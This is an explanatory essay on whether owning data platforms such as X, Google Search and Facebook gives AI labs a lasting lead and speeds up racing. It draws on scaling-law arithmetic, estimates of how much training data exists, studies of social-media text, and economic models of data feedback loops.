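# Vertical integration of data platforms and AI labs and its effect on racing

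## Background on platforms, labs and racing

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models also own a data platform, meaning a search engine, social network, video site or other service whose users generate data that the owner can keep from others. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is one of them. Its AI subsidiary, which most writers still call by its original name, xAI, develops the Grok models and runs X, formerly Twitter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, owns no search engine or social network, so it has to collect text from the open web, buy it, generate it with its own models, or draw on what people type into Claude. People who study competition and AI safety disagree about whether this difference changes which lab leads, how hard the labs race and how much safety work they skip.

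A frontier lab develops models at or near the highest capability available. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI are platform-owned labs because each shares an owner with a large search engine or social network. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs, but only in the sense that they have no such sister platform. Both have powerful shareholders and collect data from their own products.

In its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its June 2026 stock-market listing, SpaceX told investors that X was a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. It counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok at the end of March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. Social Media Today, a trade publication, highlighted another passage, in which SpaceX claimed "continuous, proprietary access" to about 350 million posts a day. SpaceX's count includes replies,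 reposts and exchanges with Grok, and may include AI-written posts.

### Where data enters an AI system

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Data can reach the model at three points.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The training program adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. Badly predicted text therefore affects the weights most. Platforms can supply their users' posts, comments and videos in bulk for this stage. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, a working paper on competition in generative AI, notes that users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, often with descriptions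 and transcripts, and that Meta trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

Post-training turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then have it produce its own and adjust the weights toward the ones that score well. The scores can come from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs, or from people's preferences. To score by preference, developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then fit a second model that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A one-point gap in score corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer. Interaction data can replace some of these comparisons. A search engine logs which results people click, and a coding tool can record which suggestions programmers keep, edit or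 delete. The product's owner gets these judgements without paying anyone to make them, although a click is a noisier judgement than a considered rating.

Grounding happens later, when someone uses the finished system. The software retrieves documents or search results and gives them to the model along with the user's question, and the model answers from them without any change to its weights. SpaceX cited this use of X in its prospectus, telling investors that live access to posts keeps Grok's answers current and aware of context.

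Grounding also requires access for longer than either kind of training does. After training on a collection of posts, a lab keeps the benefit in the model's weights even if the platform later cuts off access, though a court could still order changes. To ground answers in live posts, the lab needs access for every question, and the platform's owner can end that access overnight.

Radsch, who works at the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, sorts data by who controls it. A company may hold data from its own services, license it from other companies, take it from the public web, or generate it with AI. An independent lab can use all of these sources, but it lacks the large stock of first-party data that comes with a search engine or social network, and the power to decide who else may use that stock. Radsch puts most weight on that power and on the fresh data that comes in as people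 use a deployed system. Radsch thinks regulators will miss both if they ask only how much data a company holds.

### Vertical integration, foreclosure and racing

A company is vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of production, as when a steelmaker buys an iron mine. Here the stages are the source of the data, the lab that uses it, and often the product through which the model reaches the public. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an account by the analyst firm Sacra of the purchase of a coding tool, presents SpaceX's AI business as an attempt to own every stage, from making chips to training models to the application developers use. Integration can be benign, since it can save a company the cost of negotiating with suppliers and make engineering easier.

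Competition lawyers worry about vertical integration because it can lead to foreclosure, which is when a company denies its rivals an input or a route to customers, or raises the price, so that they compete less well. A platform that refuses a rival lab access to posts is foreclosing an input. Customer foreclosure occurs when a company makes its own assistant the default on a phone and keeps others off.

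Owning an AI lab can make a platform less willing to sell its data to other labs. Suppose a lab offers a platform a fee F for data that would improve the lab's product enough to cost a competitor L in lost profit. A platform with no lab of its own can ignore L and sell at any fee that covers its costs, but a platform that owns the competitor will refuse unless F exceeds L. Reddit, a discussion site that owns no frontier lab, sells access to its data to both OpenAI and Google. According to Radsch, X restricted the use of its posts for AI training and limited outside access to them, either to keep them for itself or to sell them.

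Owning a source of data does not by itself foreclose rivals. Radsch argues that Microsoft's use of GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, works like an exclusive license, "with foreclosure effects for rival model developers". But much of the code on GitHub is public, and other labs can train on it too. The argument is stronger for data that only Microsoft sees, such as private usage records. Independent labs can also withhold inputs from integrated companies. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, the coding tool that SpaceX had just bought, and dropped the restriction on December 2.

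Racing means developing or releasing AI faster than a lab would choose if it did not fear being overtaken. Suppose a lab would test a finished model for twelve weeks if it had no competitors, but releases it after five because another lab is close behind. The seven weeks of testing it gave up measure how much it raced. A lab that is simply quick is not racing. Nobody observes how long a lab would have tested without competitors, so most evidence of racing is indirect, such as what companies tell investors or which tests they leave out.

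Anthropic is an example of the first sort. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators embedded in its work but will not slow down by itself, because it thinks a slowdown is worthwhile only if the whole industry joins. He also finds that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That is close to the definition of racing, and it comes from a lab without a platform. But a prospectus has to warn investors about competition, so it is weaker evidence than a test that somebody cut short.

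### Who owns what in December 2026

| Owner | Lab or models | Search, social or other data platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Google DeepMind; Gemini | Search, YouTube, Android |
| Meta | Meta's AI lab | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| SpaceX | SpaceXSI, formerly xAI; Grok | X; Grok Build, formerly Cursor |
| Microsoft | Microsoft AI | Bing, LinkedIn, GitHub |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Douyin, Toutiao, TikTok outside the US |
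| Tencent | Hunyuan | WeChat, QQ |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Taobao and Tmall, both shopping sites |
| OpenAI | GPT | None; gathers data from ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Claude | None; gathers data from Claude |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek models | None; grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot | Kimi | None; Alibaba is an investor |

The platforms in the right-hand column differ in what they offer a lab. Android is an operating system, at least as valuable to Google for putting its assistant in front of people as for any text it provides. Alibaba's shopping sites hold reviews and purchase records rather than conversation. WhatsApp messages are encrypted between sender and recipient, so Meta cannot read most of them or train on them. The data a lab gets from owning a platform depends on what the platform collects and what privacy law and the terms of service let the lab use.

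xAI bought X on March 28, 2025, in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt and xAI at $80 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought the combined company on February 2, 2026, at a valuation of $250 billion. That April, Fortune (2026) reported, SpaceX signed a $10 billion collaboration with Cursor that included the right to buy the startup for $60 billion later in the year. SpaceX used that right in June, and the purchase took effect on August 14, according to Verdict, a business news site. The deals put a social network, a frontier lab and a popular programming tool under one owner in about seventeen months. In its own announcement, Cursor discussed the chips it would now be able to use and did not mention data.

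xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026. On October 4 Musk promised another change, to SpaceXSI, in a post that Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) covered the same day. The new letters stand for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump wants people to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, explained. By late October the company's legal terms gave its name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Cursor then became Grok Build, a change that Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on November 30.

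The independent labs are less separate from the platform companies than the table suggests. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, based on the stakes it projected before its November listing, which are reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Those shares generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the voting power. The same two companies also rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Microsoft had 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm in October 2025, according to Fahrutdinov, writing for the financial site Oninvest, and had already listed OpenAI among its competitors the year before. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, for $15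 billion a year by Social Media Today's reading of the SpaceX prospectus. Anthropic and OpenAI still count as independent here because none of these ties gives them access to a parent's search logs or posts.

### Two opposed hypotheses

What may be called the entrenchment hypothesis holds that exclusive data keeps a few companies in the lead and makes the race among labs more dangerous. A platform supplies its lab with data that rivals cannot get, the lab builds a better product, the product draws more users, and those users generate more data. Radsch defends the claim about market power. The claim about racing needs a further argument, because a company that nobody can catch would seem to have little reason to hurry. A lead that compounds is worth more than one that fades, so while the outcome is still open, every lab has more to gain by getting in front early. Labs without a platform may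 also try to compensate for having less data by moving faster, and safety testing is an obvious place to save time.

The sceptical hypothesis has two versions, each of which rejects a different step in this chain. The first holds that data matters little compared with computing power, talent and method. Radsch reports an argument of this kind from Abbott and Marar, who hold that companies can find substitutes for much proprietary data and that feedback loops are therefore unlikely to produce dominance in AI. If they are right, owning a platform should make little difference to which lab leads or how hard labs race. The second version accepts that platform data may create a lasting lead but denies that the lead makes matters worse. Concentration might make the leading lab more cautious, because a lab that is far ahead can wait for its test results without the risk of being overtaken that it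 would face if its nearest rival were a few weeks behind.

Both camps could quote SpaceX's prospectus, where the company lists its computing infrastructure, its model and its real-time data from X in the same passage as parts of one strategic advantage, without saying how much each contributes. Its spending is easier to interpret. In 2025, SpaceX's capital expenditure on its AI segment was $12.7 billion, about four times that segment's revenue.

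The hypotheses predict different things. If exclusive data entrenches the labs that have it, platform-owned labs should pull ahead over time, most of all on tasks where the data is hardest to replace, and independent labs should show more signs of haste. If computing power and method matter most, a lab's rank should follow those and depend little on its parent's platforms. If a secure lead makes labs more cautious, they should test more when their lead is wide and less when it narrows, regardless of where the lead came from. Mixed results are possible, since a platform's posts could help a lot with grounding answers about today's news and very little with teaching a model mathematics.

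## What platform data adds to a model

Pretraining uses more text than any other stage, so the volume of a platform's data should matter most there. Radsch reports that Meta has collected billions of Facebook posts and images in over a hundred languages for AI training, and Microsoft has trained on content from LinkedIn and Bing and code from GitHub. Posts and comments provide examples of everyday writing, sometimes in languages with few books or websites. Code helps a model learn to program. Video, with its soundtrack and captions, can be used to train models that interpret or generate moving images. How much a lab loses without this data depends on how much a model gains from additional text, which researchers can estimate with a formula.

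### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, the average of −log p that training reduces, from the model's size and the amount of text it reads. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 training runs. It takes the name Chinchilla from a model they then trained to test their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

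L is the predicted loss per token, using natural logarithms. N is the number of the model's parameters, or adjustable weights, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text can't be predicted completely. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The constant A sets how large this penalty is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the penalty from limited text.

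The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens, as a version of Meta's Llama 3 did in 2024, they give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.084 = 1.857

If a platform supplies the lab with a tenth more unique text, D rises to 16.5 trillion, the last term falls from 0.0840 to 0.0818, and the predicted loss drops by about 0.002. The geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct next token rises by about 0.2% in relative terms. A rival without the extra text could get the same improvement from a model with 8% more parameters. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model would take slightly less compute to train than the original model would with the extra text, but more to run afterwards. Even unlimited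 text would lower the predicted loss by only 0.084 at this model size.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected these constants by refitting the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they read off a chart. They found that rounding had biased the published version and that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. With the corrected constants, the extra tenth is worth half as much.

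| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Fall in loss from a tenth more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.0022 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.0019 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.0011 |

All three figures are extrapolations. The 2022 runs used at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount in the example, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found in tests that the formula's predictions get worse the further they are extended. The formula's constants also depend on the training text. For the same computing budget, the formula recommends a model of 40 billion parameters when fitted to one collection of web pages and 70 billion when fitted to another, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023).

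Labs also don't always follow the rule of thumb from the same work, about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers train a small model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run. The model in the example is trained on 214 tokens per parameter. Labs therefore want more text than the original law implied.

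More importantly, the 0.002 figure is a poor reason to dismiss platform data because an average hides most of what makes a platform distinctive. Suppose a fact determines one token in ten million, and new text raises the model's probability for that token from 0.1% to 90%. The model starts answering questions about the fact correctly, yet the average loss falls by only 0.0000007. Similarly, if a minority language makes up a thousandth of the test text, cutting the loss in that language by a full point would be a huge improvement but would lower the average by only 0.001. The formula has no term for a text's date, so it gives no extra credit for recent events, and a loss computed on text leaves out video. The formula also treats the extra tenth of data as more of the same, while a lab would want a platform's posts mainly for how they differ from the rest.

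### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the open web holds roughly 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The estimate multiplies the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the text on an average page. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open training sets, held about 130 trillion tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a newer count of over 300 billion pages in the archive, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, which include much of social media.

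A lab can use only part of this. Villalobos and colleagues think that 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, though training on that text repeatedly can increase its effective size up to fivefold. In a summary for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens after both adjustments and expected labs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. For scale, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) quotes that figure because Alibaba has not announced one for the newer Qwen3.8.

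Closed platforms hold more text than the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social networks and similar sites hold around a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and messaging apps another quadrillion. They calculated that using all of it would postpone a shortage of training data by only about a year and a half, because training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. They also doubted that anyone could use it all, because much of it is private, its quality is probably lower, and it is divided among several companies. This division is less of an obstacle for a platform-owned lab, which has exclusive access to its own platform's share.

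X's posts add less to a training set than their volume of 350 million a day suggests. The median post is about 30 tokens long in the sample used in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025). At that length, a day's posts contain roughly 10 billion tokens and a year's nearly 4 trillion. If 10 to 40% of those are worth keeping, a year of X adds between 3 and 10% to a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The archive goes back to 2006 and would add more, but even doubling the training set lowers the loss by only 0.015, based on the published constants.

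A lab without a platform can also read its text again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on up to sixteen passes over the same text, and compared them with models of the same size that read only fresh text. They define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number read in total, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same loss. A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as new text, and 0 means that they are worthless. For a second pass η came out between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to one half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, which is four or five for a model that reads 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for one that reads 300.

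That may not hold for large models. If it did, a lab with 15 trillion tokens could read them twice with almost no penalty and more than make up for a missing tenth. But the example model is about 200 times the size of the largest in that experiment, and when Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. Earlier work, summarized in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), found almost no penalty for about four passes, useful gains up to about 16 and none after 40. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that too many passes do harm: a model of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens began to overfit, fitting the quirks of its training text at the expense of new text, and its loss rose. Rereading therefore gives a lab the equivalent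 of a few times its text at most.

### The quality of social-media text

Xing and colleagues tested how training on X posts affects a model. From a public collection of one million posts, they built two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each. One contained short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and the other contained long posts that nobody had reacted to. They continued the pretraining of four finished models on mixtures of the two, then gave every model the same brief instruction training. On a test of grade-school science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 77.2 beforehand, 72.1 after the long, ignored posts and 57.2 after the short, popular ones. On a task of picking out common words in a long document, it scored 83.7 after the long posts and 52.3 after the short ones. The popular posts also made the model more willing to go along with harmful requests, raising its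 score on a measure of this from 61.4 to 88.8.

Xing and colleagues trained small models only on posts at the end of pretraining, whereas a lab would mix posts into trillions of tokens of other text. When popular posts made up a fifth of the mixture, the science score was 71.2, slightly below the 72.1 with none. When they sorted posts by writing quality instead, training on the better posts left the score almost unchanged at 76.6. Filtering therefore removes most of the damage, but the experiment provides no evidence that posts improve a model's reasoning.

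Pretraining from scratch gives similar results. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained small models on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, sorted by type. Opinion writing raised the models' scores, while interactive discussion, the type closest to a comment thread, lowered them when it replaced how-to guides, informative descriptions and opinion.

Posts do help a model understand other posts, but even for this, data from one platform can partly replace data from another. In the tests for *SMILE* (2023), a set of tasks about social-media language, a model trained only on Twitter did best on the Twitter tasks. But a model trained only on Reddit came third on the Reddit tasks, behind one trained on Facebook and one trained on four platforms together.

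Minority-language text and video are harder to replace. A language with few websites may have most of its written conversation on Facebook, and research summarized in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining* suggests that good text in another language makes up for only part of what is missing. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens. They thought this too little to solve a shortage of text, but a lab that wants to generate video cannot train on text instead.

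### Post-training

Post-training needs much less data than pretraining, and the data's fit to the task matters more than its volume. The Chinese lab DeepSeek relied mainly on 600,000 synthetic reasoning examples to fine-tune its R1 reasoning model, according to *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), an assessment for the European think tank cep. Even at 5,000 tokens each, those examples would amount to one five-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set.

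At this stage, a platform contributes records of how people reacted to something. For example, someone using a search engine types a query, clicks a result, comes back after a few seconds and rephrases the query. The first result was probably unhelpful, and the new query gives a better idea of what the person wanted. Upvotes on a discussion site rank several answers to the same question. With enough of these records, a model can learn which of two answers people prefer and how to interpret a vague request.

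Radsch regards such data as critical for fine-tuning, evaluation and personalization, and argues that rivals often cannot get it because it arises inside closed services. Radsch describes what companies collect and makes a good case that the data is exclusive, but does not establish how much it improves a model. User reactions can also be a misleading guide to which data is useful for training. In the experiment on X posts, a post's popularity predicted damage to the model better than its length did.

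An independent lab can collect ratings and corrections from its own users, and it can also have a model judge answers. Villalobos and colleagues mentioned efforts to train models on critiques written by other models, but considered it unclear whether synthetic data would work as well in areas where answers are hard to check.

### Grounding

The exclusive part of a platform's data matters much more in grounding. A search index lets a model find rare facts that are not in its weights, and live posts let it answer questions about this morning's events. Average loss does not show these benefits, and more computing power cannot supply them, because no model of any size can work out who won an election from text written before the vote.

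Whether a lab can find a substitute for a platform's data depends on where else the information exists. When several news outlets cover an event, a lab can license the coverage from any outlet willing to sell. Küsters and Kullas report that OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and Le Monde, among others. According to Radsch, Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Google were worth $60 million each. An eyewitness's post on X may be the only source until a reporter picks it up, so a substitute arrives late. For questions about what people on X are saying, there is almost no substitute for X's own data.

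OpenAI launched web search in October 2024 without owning a search engine. This is evidence that independent labs can ground their models' answers in search results. They may still pay more to do so, or get worse results on questions where one platform has the only copy of the relevant data.

### What an independent lab can use instead

Licensed data is the closest substitute for a platform's text, and frontier labs can afford it. Küsters and Kullas collect reported prices: OpenAI pays News Corp over $250 million for five years of content, partly in credits for its technology; Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year; and Microsoft paid the academic publisher Taylor & Francis $10 million. The News Corp deal is about $50 million a year, less than half a percent of what SpaceX invested in its AI segment in 2025. Such sums are a serious obstacle for a start-up, which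 may also face copyright claims. Anthropic settled one with book authors in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. Reddit, Quora and Yahoo back Real Simple Licensing, a scheme that would let labs buy rights from many sites through one organization. In January 2026, Küsters and Kullas could not yet tell whether the leading labs would join.

The supply of synthetic data, which models write, is limited mainly by computing power. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues calculated as 36.5 trillion a year, close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Training models repeatedly on model output risks model collapse, in which unusual material drops out first and the text becomes more and more alike. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Synthetic text can therefore replace the ordinary part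 of a platform's archive better than it can replace the odd facts and turns of phrase that make the archive distinctive.

For mathematics, programming and games, labs may not need much human-written text. They can use reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic test can score. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic data from attempts at geometry problems. Küsters and Kullas expect this kind of training to shift labs from scraping the web toward building precise tasks. A social network has little to contribute to such tasks. A code platform has more, since a repository that comes with tests is almost a finished task, but a lab can use public repositories or pay engineers to write new ones.

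Paying people to produce data is practical only when a small amount is enough. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is too expensive for pretraining, but post-training needs much less data. If an expert charged, for illustration, $100 per worked example, a set as large as DeepSeek's would cost $60 million, about the price of a Reddit licence. Experts can also explain why an answer is wrong, which click data doesn't show.

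Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It gives a lab some of the benefit of data it never had, because the stronger model's outputs reflect its training data, including any private posts or logs. Mark Zuckerberg promoted the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights Meta released, partly as a good model to distil from. But distillation only works if the stronger model's developer allows it or fails to prevent it, and it provides no information about events after that model was trained. These limits make it more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

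### The argument over barriers to entry

Economists and lawyers have debated this as a question about barriers to entry, the costs or obstacles that keep new competitors out of a market. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, Abbott and Marar (2026) argue that data is not one. They use a demanding definition, under which an entry cost is a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under whatever policy might remove it. By that definition, a platform's data could give its lab a large and lasting lead without being a barrier, if forcing the platform to share it would do more harm than good. Some of their disagreement with Radsch is therefore about what the law should do, which experiments on data can't resolve.

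Their factual case is that newcomers can get enough data from open collections, licences and synthetic text, and that extra data brings diminishing returns. They cite Korinek and Vipra's count of seventeen labs that had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. This is good evidence that newcomers can get enough pretraining text, because most of those labs cannot have had a large platform behind them. They also cite usage in December 2025, when ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use and Google's Gemini 14.6%. As they acknowledge, ChatGPT owes some of its popularity to coming first, so this is weaker evidence. They count Grok among the models trained entirely on public web data, even though the description they quote lists X as a source.

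Manne and Auer (2024) made this argument earlier, in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, and Abbott and Marar rely on it. Manne and Auer wrote that Meta arguably had the world's largest collection of real chats, yet OpenAI released the first hugely successful chatbot. In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, had 19.5 million. In image generation, Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion drew more visits than anything from Google or Meta, despite those companies' huge photo and video collections. Manne and Auer concluded that having enough data matters far more than having the most.

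For pretraining text, that conclusion fits the scaling law and is probably right. But their cases are chatbots and image generators from 2023, in a market they described as still in flux. A platform can own valuable data without having put it to good use yet, so an early failure by Google or Meta is only modest evidence that the data was worth little. The cases barely cover search sessions and live posts, which Radsch's side cares about most. Radsch's evidence covers more kinds of data, from posts and video to code and usage records, but it documents who holds the data and how they use it, and a company may use data that makes little difference.

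Küsters and Kullas take a position between the two camps. They judge that concerns about training data have "modestly increased" since 2024 but remain moderate, and they worry more about computing power, which they call the most significant bottleneck. Most of their evidence on data concerns licensed text from publishers, synthetic text and the growing number of capable open models. They are more concerned about interaction data. Users who switch assistants cannot take with them the conversation history that made the old one helpful, and the paper suggests exploring a requirement that dominant assistants let users export it. This concern applies to ChatGPT at least as much as to Gemini, so the lab with interaction data that rivals lack may be an independent one.

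## The feedback loop between users, data and quality

A lab can buy text from a publisher, but it gets interaction data mainly by having many users. If that data improves the product, the product attracts more users, who generate more data. An article in Network Law Review about a working paper by Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland applied this idea to ChatGPT and its early rivals, and added that a larger user base helps pay for the next, more expensive round of training. Each step is plausible, but the loop leads to dominance only if every step has a strong effect.

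### When a loop tips a market

Suppose a chatbot gains 10% more users. Their questions give its owner up to 10% more logs to train on, depending on how much users' settings and privacy law exclude. Engineers use the logs to improve the model, and some of a rival's users notice and switch. If the improvement attracts another 5%, those newcomers' data may attract 2.5% more, and the total gain levels off at 20%. If it attracts another 12%, each round is bigger than the last, and the company ends up with almost everyone, which economists call market tipping.

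A large company can tip a market this way only if more data still noticeably improves its product and the improvement is big enough to make people switch. But a model that has learned from a million questions about boiling an egg gains almost nothing from the next one, and people often stay with a slightly worse product out of habit or because their employer pays for it.

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled a market in which both conditions hold. Two firms take turns improving their products. If Δ is firm 1's quality minus firm 2's, firm 1's share of the users is (1 + Δ)/2, up to a maximum of 1. A firm whose share was D in the previous round pays this much to raise its quality by x:

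γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

Here γ sets the base difficulty of improving the product, and α sets how much a lack of user data adds to the cost. The second cost term is 0.1αx for a firm with 90% of the users and 0.9αx for its rival.

For example, suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, each firm's revenue equals its share, and both firms look only one move ahead. The best improvement is then x = 0.5 − 0.5(1 − D). A leader that starts with 60% of the users improves by 0.3, which raises its share to 75%. The rival, now with 25%, can justify an improvement of only 0.125. Over the next four moves, the leader's share goes to 69%, 86%, 82% and 100%. After that, the rival's best investment is zero, so the leader can stop investing too. If user data has no effect on cost (α = 0), both firms improve by 0.5 on every turn, and the leader's share alternates between 85% and 60%.

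Prüfer and Schottmüller proved a more general version for firms that plan ahead. Given enough time, almost any initial difference in quality tips the market toward one firm, and then both firms innovate little. Until it tips, each firm could win or lose a monopoly, which could also tempt it to cut safety work.

Their result depends on quality having no upper limit. They acknowledge that with a limit, the smaller firm would eventually catch up as the leader ran out of improvements to make. Their cost formula also favors large firms, since going from 80% to 90% of the market saves as much as going from 10% to 20%. They therefore assume that data stays valuable at large scale, which is the point in dispute for AI.

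The theory also covers connected markets, where user data from one market helps a firm improve its product in another. A company that dominates the first market can use its data to take over the second, even against established firms. This is the part of the theory closest to the case of a platform-owned lab. Google's search logs would make Gemini cheaper to improve than a chatbot without them, but only to the extent that search logs make a chatbot better.

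### Fast and slow diminishing returns

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, allow the value of data to level off. In their model, a product is worth s + f(N) to its users. N is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, which stands for the amount of data it has, and f is its learning curve. Everything else about the product goes into s. An entrant E with less data can still beat the incumbent I if s_E − s_I is at least

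A = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firms put on the next period relative to this one. A is a weighted average of the current and future gaps between the two firms' learning curves, with each curve drawn as if that firm served everyone from now on.

Suppose both firms have the learning curve f(N) = 100(1 − r^N), so that data can add at most 100 points of value. If r is 0.5, each period of data closes half the remaining distance to 100, and returns diminish fast. If r is 0.95, each period closes only a twentieth of it. With δ at 0.9, the entrant needs the following advantage in s:

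| Returns to data | Periods of data, entrant and incumbent | Needed if firms set prices | Needed if both products are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminish fast | 1 and 9 | 9.1 | 49.8 |
| Diminish fast | 5 and 45 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Diminish slowly | 1 and 9 | 22.1 | 32.0 |
| Diminish slowly | 5 and 45 | 46.5 | 67.4 |

The incumbent has nine times as much data as the entrant in every row, but the lead the entrant needs ranges from almost nothing to more than half of all the value that data can add. When returns diminish quickly, five periods of data are nearly as good as 45. When returns diminish more slowly, the incumbent's advantage doubles as both firms' data grows fivefold.

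Prices matter because an entrant can sell below cost at first, gather data and earn the money back later. If both products are free, the entrant has no price to cut, and users choose whichever is better today. This helps explain why the feedback loop could be more dangerous in search, which is free, than in AI services that charge.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, all customers have the same tastes, so one firm always gets the whole market. The model can therefore show how much better a challenger has to be to win, but not whether a market with varied tastes would tip to one firm. It also leaves out data from other sources. Hagiu and Wright (2021) write in *Data enabled learning policy implications* that unique customer data has lost most of its value in speech recognition.

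### Learning across users and about one user

Hagiu and Wright distinguish across-user learning from within-user learning. Google Maps is their example of the first, because it gets better for every driver when one driver's phone reports a traffic jam. Their example of the second is Google's Nest thermostat, which learns when a particular household likes the heating on. Chatbots do both. Ratings that help train the next model can benefit everyone, while a stored memory of someone's projects benefits only that person.

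In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant needs the same advantage whether products learn across users or within each user, but the reasons differ. Across-user learning makes the popular product better even for a newcomer. Within-user learning makes it harder for customers to leave, because another product would have to learn about them from scratch. The winning firm earns less from within-user learning, since customers who foresee being locked in demand a better price at the start. If products learn in both ways, people have a reason to choose the one they expect others to choose, even when the products are free and users can leave at any time. Hagiu and Wright think this probably helps Google against Bing.

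A platform-owned lab might not have to get to know a new customer from scratch, because its parent may already have years of that person's searches or posts. The law can prevent the lab from using that data. Ribera Martínez (2026) describes sweeping bans by digital regulators on combining data from different services, and objects that rules written for older platforms fit language models badly and could stifle innovation. Such bans would disadvantage a platform-owned lab more than an independent one, which has fewer services to draw data from.

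### A threshold for the flywheel

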